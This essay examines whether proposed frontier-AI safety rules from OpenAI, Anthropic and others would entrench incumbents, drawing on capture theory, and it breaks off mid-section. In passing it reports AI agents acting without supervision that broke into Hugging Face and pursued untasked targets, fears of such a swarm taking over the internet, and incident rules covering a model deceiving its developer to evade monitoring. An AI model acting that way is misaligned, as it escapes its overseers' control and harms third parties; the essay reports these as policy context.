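# Regulatory capture in AI: whether safety rules entrench the leading developers, and how rules can bind any maker of a risky system

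## What regulatory capture is and how rules can favour large firms

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the interests of the regulated industry instead of the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and banks. It now comes up often in arguments about artificial intelligence because companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have asked governments to regulate those systems. Critics suspect that the rules these companies favour would hold back smaller competitors more than they would protect the public.

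The systems in dispute are general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. To train one, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or "weights", until it performs well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

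Lawmakers who write a safety rule for such models have to decide whom it binds and what it requires. They can set a coverage threshold, a level of compute, revenue, spending or capability above which the rule applies. The strictest requirement is prior approval, which makes a developer obtain permission, such as a licence, before training or releasing a model. A milder law might require capability tests, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Or it might require the developer to give access to an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests the models or checks the company's safety practices.

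People in this debate take four positions, and some combine them. Some people, including some at the leading developers, want rules that bind only the largest developers. Others reply that such rules will entrench incumbents, the firms already established in the market, whatever exemptions the rules contain. A third group thinks companies get their way mostly by weakening or preventing rules. A fourth would aim the law at uses and harms rather than at the models, often through liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Dickinson (2026), for example, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that technology-specific statutes entrench incumbents and that the general law on fraud, injury and contract can already deal with AI.

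### Why an industry would want regulation

Until the late 1960s, most economists assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures, according to Borges in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, had reason to doubt this. He and Claire Friedland had studied electricity regulation and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022). In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and are its main beneficiaries.

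Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get a cash subsidy, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or suppress substitutes and promote complements (butter producers would like less margarine and more bread). Stigler thought industries usually prefer something other than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices. On his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well, but the refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery.

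Established firms therefore have reason to want barriers to entry, which are costs or legal requirements that new competitors must meet and that keep some of them out. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business, had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades, even though freight grew enormously and there were more than 5,000 applications a year. Stigler argued that every industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry.

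Voters have little reason to fight such rules. An import quota greatly benefits a refiner but costs each motorist only a little. To oppose it, the motorist would have to learn about it and hundreds of other policies with similarly small costs, then cast one vote on all of them every few years. The refiners already know the subject, and they can offer a political party the votes and resources it needs. A legislator who turns down ten large industries makes ten determined enemies and earns little thanks. Borges, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, adds that small groups organise more easily because each member keeps a bigger share of the gain, so fewer of them leave the others to pay for the lobbying. A market with a handful of frontier developers fits that description fairly well.

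Stigler observed that politics tends to give small firms more weight than the market does, because they have votes and sympathy, which complicates the use of his theory against AI rules. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily consumption, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Rules that protect an industry from outsiders can therefore still favour its smaller members. But those refiners already existed, whereas a company that has not yet been founded has no votes.

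Stigler tested the theory on two sets of American data. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the railways had reason to want low limits because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where more highways had good surfaces. All three predictions held, and the results were statistically significant. The clearest case was in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving two or more railway stations, and so competing with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while one serving a single station could carry 14,000.

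He found much less support in occupational licensing. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where its members were numerous and lived in large cities. All the statistically significant results fit this prediction, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. He reported a "modicum" of support from comparing occupations, because members of the licensed ones had higher incomes and worked less often for businesses, which would have had a motive to resist licensing.

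That is thin evidence for a claim about regulation in general. According to a critique in ProMarket, the regressions were of the most basic kind and had no robustness checks. The trucking test also used road quality to represent public concern about damaged highways, so it found that the public interest influenced the rules alongside the railways' interest. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, who refined the theory in the 1970s, grants that capture fits trucking and licensing. He thinks it fits less well with the health, safety and environmental rules that were already spreading when Stigler's article came out. AI safety rules look more like those later rules, although a compulsory licence to train a model would in some ways resemble the airline board's regulation.

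### How a firm can profit from a rule it has to obey

A company can gain even from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses when this is profitable and compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the losses later. Raising a rival's costs brings in profit immediately, doesn't require large financial reserves, and works even if the rival survives as a weaker competitor. For instance, a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

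Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms that follow it. Suppose a new requirement raises the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, by M. The fringe makes less, and the dominant firm can sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. The price goes up by

M ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

where s is the dominant firm's market share, d measures how strongly buyers cut back when prices rise, and f measures how strongly the fringe's output responds to price. The dominant firm gains if this exceeds the rise in its own average cost. Take some invented numbers: a 60 percent market share, d of 0.5 and f of 2. A requirement that adds $1 to the fringe's marginal cost then raises the price by about 62 cents, and the dominant firm comes out ahead so long as the rule costs it less than 62 cents a unit.

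Buyers usually lose from this. Salop and Scheffman allow for exceptions, such as when the change also makes people want the product more. But their measure of welfare counts only buyers and sellers, and safety rules often exist to protect other people.

Much of the cost of an AI safety rule would also be fixed, unlike the cost in the model, so it would not grow with the size of the firm. Reading the statute and writing the safety report costs roughly the same for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. If compliance cost $2 million a year (another invented figure), a firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on compliance, and a firm with $20 million would spend 10 percent. A fixed cost does not change marginal cost, so it does not raise prices in the way just described. The harm comes from driving small firms out or deterring founders from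 starting. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, and they examine fixed costs. A simple remedy is to exempt small firms, which removes the whole burden from them until they grow to the threshold.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Rules that suit an industry seldom pass only because the industry wants them. When the economist Bruce Yandle joined the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this by analogy with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws out of conviction. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors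 had to close. Regulators were also content, because a uniform ban is easy to administer.

A company's gain from a rule does not show that the rule is bad, though people often use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to suggest that a law is a racket. A law that requires smoke alarms benefits the companies that make them, and it may still save lives. Bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws, but their income has no bearing on whether those laws reduced drunkenness.

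The story is more useful as a guide to drafting. The bootleggers profited because the law stopped licensed sellers but left illegal ones running. If police had enforced the law equally against both, the Baptists would still have supported it, but the bootleggers would not. Drafters of an AI rule can likewise check whether each requirement depends on how dangerous a system is, regardless of who made it, or whether some makers of equally dangerous systems escape.

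### What people mean by capture, and what would prove it

The theories so far mostly concern entry-barrier capture, in which strict rules keep rivals out. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe that most people who warn of capture in AI also have this in mind. But scholars now also use the word when firms weaken regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call it corrosive capture when firms get rules, or their enforcement, made weaker than the public interest requires. They point to preemption, in which federal law overrides US state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that freed the institutions they supervised from state mortgage laws. In the book's closing chapter, *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter judge that industries now probably press to shrink regulation considerably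 more often than to expand it.

Regulators may also come to think like the industry without being bribed, which is called cultural capture. Officials tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, people they know socially and people of higher status, and they may not notice. Carpenter and Moss expect cultural capture to weaken rules more often than it builds barriers, because every firm can agree on lower costs, whereas a barrier helps some firms and hurts others. So a person who calls an AI law "regulatory capture" may mean that it is too strict, that it is too weak, or that the officials who wrote it have come to think like the industry.

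Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field, as Borges reports it, defines capture broadly, as companies swaying or manipulating the decisions of their own supervisors. Influence alone would be too weak a test, because companies know things about their own models that officials do not, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test, under which anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

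Most accusations of capture show only that some firm gained, but nearly every policy benefits somebody. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell harder on small firms, and they called this predation. Carpenter and Moss object to inferring a motive from a pattern of costs in this way. A case from radio shows how wrong such inferences can be. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcasting band, which suited the existing stations, and later writers made this a textbook case of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers had also wanted the decision.

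The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss real cases because efforts to influence regulators are often hard to document. For AI, determining the public interest is probably harder. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring it by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works when an agency drifts from its statute, but it helps little when companies are lobbying over what the statute should contain, as in much of the dispute over AI.

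A rule can be worth keeping even when capture is proven. Moss and Carpenter weigh a regulation's benefits against its costs and the further loss that capture causes. If a rule prevents $10 billion of harm, costs $4 billion to obey and loses $3 billion of its value to industry influence, the public is still $3 billion better off than with no rule, and the sensible response is to repair it. They call this weak capture. Capture is strong when the loss is so large that the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one, and they suspect such cases are rare. Their evidence comes mainly from American agencies that work under judicial review and must take public comments, so it applies only loosely to a new AI regulator. The loss from an entry barrier is also unusually hard to measure, because it includes whatever the excluded firms would have made.

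## What the leading developers have proposed, and their case that it spares small firms

Since 2023 the leading developers have asked for licences, then for published safety reports, and most recently for compulsory testing, which in some versions comes with a power to stop a dangerous model. Throughout, they have said the rules should burden a few very large companies and spare smaller ones. How far the rules would do that depends on details such as which developers they cover and what an agency can do when a model fails its tests.

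### From licences to published reports

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capability and revoke licences when necessary. Later that month Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. No later proposal from these companies comes as close to the airline board in Stigler's account, because a company without a licence could not have built such a model. Altman told the senators that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he warned against burdens that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. He added that small firms would still have to comply with some rules,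 because a smaller model can also do great harm.

Two years later, in May 2025, he had turned against prior approval and told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI had also opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required risk assessments and a means of shutting a model down (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*).

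Anthropic settled on transparency for a different reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, chief executDario Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company believed AI might one day help make biological weapons, but could not tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written that early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that legislators could use the evidence to write stricter rules later. It supported California's SB 53 in 2025, along with New York's RAISE Act and then Illinois's SB 315.

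Anthropic wanted the same at the federal level. When Republicans in Congress proposed in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei objected in the *New York Times* and called for a national transparency standard. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he argued that Anthropic already published such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, but that their incentive to continue might weaken as models became more powerful. That is a fair reason for a law. But because the three companies already had such policies, the law would have cost them very little, and Salop and Scheffman showed how a standard that costs the large firm almost nothing can still hurt its rivals.

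By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability convinced him that AI now matters to national security. He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposes an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees the safety of American aircraft.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

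The duties in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the US federal government, would apply only to developers that meet two conditions. Its models must take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and either its yearly AI revenue must exceed $500 million or its yearly budget for AI research and development must exceed $1 billion.

A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them, and a thousand such chips would need about four months. A well-funded start-up could manage that, so the framework relies on its revenue and research-spending thresholds to spare small firms. A company with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million would have no obligations under this framework, however much compute it used.

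The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A covered developer would have to test its models for each risk, publish a safety framework that explains how it evaluates the risks and names the executive responsible, and certify every year that it had complied. Whenever it released a model that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards than earlier ones, it would have to publish a system card describing the model's tests, abilities and limits. At least every six months, it would also have to publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including substantially riskier ones used only internally.

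Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. Anthropic's definition includes the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Within six months of the law's passage, each covered developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, question the company and publish a review stating its disagreements. Anthropic admits a mature profession of such evaluators does not yet exist. It suggests building one with government or pooled funding, and using ratings and random assignment to stop companies from shopping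 for a lenient evaluator.

Anthropic is least definite about blocking. It thinks there should be some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, and it gives legislators a set of options to combine. An agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator lacked independence or competence.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
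- The developer or the evaluator found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to sue instead of acting directly, and bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

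This is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, whereas under these options a company could release a model without prior approval, and the agency could intervene only after a violation. A newcomer that grew past the thresholds would have to pay for reports and an evaluator but would not have to wait for permission.

Anthropic also suggests that the agency hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standard. Among covered models, this comes close to regulating by risk, regardless of who made the system. But an equally capable model from a company below the money thresholds would be exempt from all of these duties. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, saying that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense.

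On state law, Anthropic's stated position is that Congress should preempt only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only for the functions that regime covers. Complying with federal law would not protect a company from liability. (In October a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise the part on preemption, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).)

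### OpenAI's blueprint and its change of position in September

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out eight days before Anthropic's framework. It proposes a federal law that builds on the laws of California, New York and Illinois and adds federal testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that already evaluates models for companies that volunteer. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

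CAISI could not stop a release, however. It would report on the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would decide what to do, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The deadline protects any developer from a slow agency, and a young company with one finished model and little cash probably needs that protection most. But it also lets Congress disable the requirement by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI asks Congress first to make CAISI a permanent institution with sufficient funding and special hiring powers, so it recognizes that the plan depends on them.

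OpenAI says a federal law should avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups and "reduce risk without locking today's industry structure into law". It would limit compulsory evaluation to the most capable systems, though it proposes no compute or revenue thresholds. It also recommends that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. This could affect competition more than the compulsory evaluation itself, because it would make an evaluation a condition of selling to a very large customer. Newcomers would then need to get one as quickly as the incumbents do.

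OpenAI's plan differs most from Anthropic's on state law. Once Congress had a comprehensive framework in place, OpenAI wanted it to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, but leave states free to legislate on subjects such as child protection and electricity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for specifying preemption far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions to do the assessing, without which the scheme cannot work.

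Over the summer OpenAI moved toward supporting binding rules. In July a group of its AI agents, acting without human supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published an essay saying that voluntary commitments were no longer adequate and urging Congress to pass binding rules before it adjourned in December. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that he wanted common testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI also endorsed four state bills in California, including some it had lobbied against.

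Lehane wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do, not on the company's size. Infobae's *Algo más que compromisos voluntarios* (2026) interprets this as a way to reach small firms with high-risk technology, which a test of revenue or headcount would miss. Yet OpenAI also said that the framework should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and that nobody should use it to restrict open-weight models. The two statements are consistent only as long as those few companies build all the dangerous systems. If a firm of thirty people trained a model that could help make a biological weapon, a capability rule would have to bind it, which would break the promise to spare small firms. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the firm and therefore fail to cover its model.

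Jolyen reports that by November Lehane had called for mechanisms to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, in an essay on the 2028 presidential election. This went further than the powers OpenAI had been willing to give CAISI in June.

### Pacing the frontier

Testing a finished model does little about the speed at which companies build the next one. Two essays by Amodei address that speed. In the earlier one, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its makers' intentions, might be able to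 take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, who would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states.

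The middle step may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei wanted a waiver, and some critics think it could lead to a cartel. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that companies should not wait for Congress, because laws take time. He wanted them to set standards together in parallel with legislation, with embedded evaluators to verify that each company keeps its commitments. Altman publicly agreed that frontier development needed pacing.

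The sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November and turned from agreements between companies to legislation. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The law he outlines would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and rests on five principles:

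- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** What Anthropic had promised in September would become compulsory.
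- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** The law would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

For the last of these, Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, according to UA.News. He preferred capability thresholds set by an agency.

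This goes well beyond the June framework. An agency could stop a model before its developer had offered it to anyone, and it would have to judge whether safety had kept up with capability. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Still, the more judgement an agency exercises, the more it matters whom its officials listen to, and they can be swayed without bribery through the cultural capture that Carpenter and Moss describe.

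Anthropic adopted parts of the plan voluntarily. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would prove its safeguards at one level before moving to the next. UA.News notes that they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

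### The argument that the burden falls only on those who can bear it

The developers answer the charge of entrenchment by arguing that a company that can pay for the chips, electricity and researchers behind a frontier model can also pay a few dozen people to test it and write reports. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, the level at which Anthropic's spending test applies, would add 2 percent to that spending. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. The thresholds exempt the small firms that a fixed cost would hurt most.

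The rules would also not apply to most of the AI industry. A start-up that builds a medical or legal product on another company's model would not have to produce a risk report, because it doesn't train a frontier model. It might even benefit, since it could show its customers an independent review of the model it uses.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes this reasoning further by sorting developers into tiers. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. Only very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed organisation for ongoing assessment. A critic of the bill, amuseonx, concedes in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that a garage start-up would not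 face a licensing board on its first day, but worries that too few licensed assessors will exist, which could hold up a growing company that reaches the top tier.

The affordability argument is strong as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. It shows that the covered companies can afford to comply, but it doesn't show that the exempt ones are harmless. If a later technique let a small firm build an equally dangerous model cheaply, legislators would have to choose between burdening the firm and leaving the danger unregulated.

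The leading developers also explain why they want a law instead of relying on voluntary restraint. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei notes in Parekh's account, so a company that kept its best model out of research for 90 days could lose its entire lead. If every leading company had to wait, none would lose ground to the others. One company's caution also does not protect the public from a careless competitor. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments.

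Anthropic's own conduct fits this argument. It is trying a 14-day wait on its own, but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer. This gap is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that sincerely wanted the longer wait but feared losing its place would act the same way as one unwilling to accept the discipline it recommends.

A compulsory wait also differs from an ordinary barrier to entry because it slows the leaders' research and leaves a smaller follower free to catch up, at least until the follower reaches the frontier. Unlike in Salop and Scheffman's model, the burden falls on the dominant firms. Among the leaders, though, a common wait tends to preserve their current ranking. In the September essay, Amodei presents this as an attraction, writing that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

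### Supporters outside the companies

Some supporters of binding rules for the leading developers have no frontier model to protect. One is Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the course of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block releases and internal training. He expects disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature, and he sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power. He still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

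Lifland objects that Amodei asks for too little. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied generously to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, and postponing its training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from wide distributions, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Lifland would cap the computing power used for AI research, though he would prefer to pause that research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

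Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, agrees in his newsletter thezvi that federal frontier rules should leave states free to go further and should not replace liability. He doubts that the proposals would force companies to do much. He argues that a company could follow the letter of a reporting rule without revealing much, and he includes Anthropic, which wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He also reports that, to protect trade secrets, the labs have not given embedded evaluators all the access that "employee-like" implies.

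In Yandle's story these people would be the Baptists. Their support shows that someone can favour strict rules for the leading companies without hoping to profit from them, though not that a particular bill is well drafted. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the capture charge, because he argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the fight over AI rules is public and most people are wary of the industry.

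Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further than the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that their bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Casar wants to ban because people could not control it. A ban on that ground would apply equally to the largest and smallest developers, and having a compliance department would not exempt either from it.

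## The case that these rules would entrench the leading developers

Critics of these proposals expect the burden to spread sooner or later from a few rich companies to smaller developers and open-weight models, and many of them think the leading companies want this.

Critics were making this accusation before most of the rules were proposed. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published a "Little Tech" agenda that distinguished the interests of start-ups from those of big technology companies and called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team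 Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at a free-market think tank, has observed that AI incumbents often write the regulation they benefit from, according to R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*. The article attributes this to lawmakers' lack of expertise, which leads them to turn to the firms they want to regulate and produces "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats".

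David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, soon after the company had supported California's SB 53. He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (both quoted in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack perplexing and replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

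Meta makes a similar case, although it is a very large company itself. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that more rules would suit his company. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* recalls him saying that "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources" to comply, while a small one might struggle. By August 2026 Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic and had just released an open-weight model. Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) reports on an essay in which Zuckerberg preferred close cooperation between labs and government to "a rigid process and review timeline" and wanted to remove hurdles for American open models. He also described the concentration of superintelligent AI in a few companies as the real danger, according to The Indian Express' *Personal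 AI for everyone, billions for data centres*.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Audits, safety reports and legal staff are fixed costs, so they weigh most on small companies.
2. The leading developers help to write the tests, and the tests will suit their own models.
3. Legislators can lower the thresholds later, and they will.
4. Waiting for approval does most harm to companies that are short of cash.
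5. Developers of open-weight models cannot comply with some of the rules at all.
6. Competition therefore falls.

Steps 1 to 5 are empirical claims, some of them predictions, and they are not equally secure.

Few people dispute that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Erick Erickson's column in Townhall, most of which he says Anthropic's Claude wrote, argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of audits and a start-up cannot. An exemption removes this burden for companies below the threshold but not for those just above it. If compliance cost the hypothetical $20 million a year used earlier, a developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue would pay 4 percent of it, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.04 percent. A founder whose company is nearing the threshold might prefer to sell it to an incumbent.

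The second step is partly documented. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already share testing protocols and publicly commit to common capability thresholds. A company that helps set a threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model clears it. But that influence could be harmless, or even useful, since these companies know the most about testing. To show that they had biased the tests in their own favor, a critic would need evidence such as a rival's model that failed although it was no more dangerous than models the leaders had passed.

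Anthropic's own framework partly supports the critics' third step. It proposes reviewing the coverage criteria at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Legislators could then lower the threshold to cover smaller developers, though they could also raise it. If dangerous models do become cheaper to train, a lower threshold would only reflect the change in risk. To make their case, the critics need to show that legislators would lower it even when the risk had not changed.

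A scheme that exempts small firms can still harm customers, even if its threshold never moves. During the Great Depression Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high for customers. He tailored the plan to firms with at least 50 employees, which The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* calls "the 'frontier' threshold of its time".

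The fourth step depends on which proposal becomes law. Suppose a start-up has $60 million and spends $10 million a month. A three-month wait for permission would use up half its money, while an incumbent would keep selling its existing model. The danger is greatest under the licences proposed in 2023, and probably under Amodei's November outline. The June 2026 proposals require no permission, though OpenAI's would still make a company wait for an evaluation.

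The fifth claim is true of only some duties. A developer can test an open-weight model and write a risk report about it before publishing it. It cannot withdraw the copies afterwards, so it could not obey an order to restrict a model already in use. The American Conservative asks whether open models are the real target, though it concedes that Amodei's September essay does not mention them. In July he had called for safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", as the Indian Express article notes. Erickson's column names Meta as the competitor most exposed. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it can afford any audit. The threat to Meta is a duty to restrict models already in use, which no developer that publishes weights can fulfil.

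The conclusion also depends on whether the companies held back would otherwise have competed with the leaders, which is doubtful at the very top of the market. Sacks himself says that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly, and they got it through chips, money and talent, without any of these laws. Rules would probably do more damage further down the market. According to Khaleej Times, advanced and cheaper open models from Chinese developers have pushed American companies to lower their prices. Customers would lose the benefit of that pressure if the rules kept such models out.

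### Sacks's challenge

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Sacks, who by then helped to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered "go ahead" the next day in a post that Townhall (2026) reprints.

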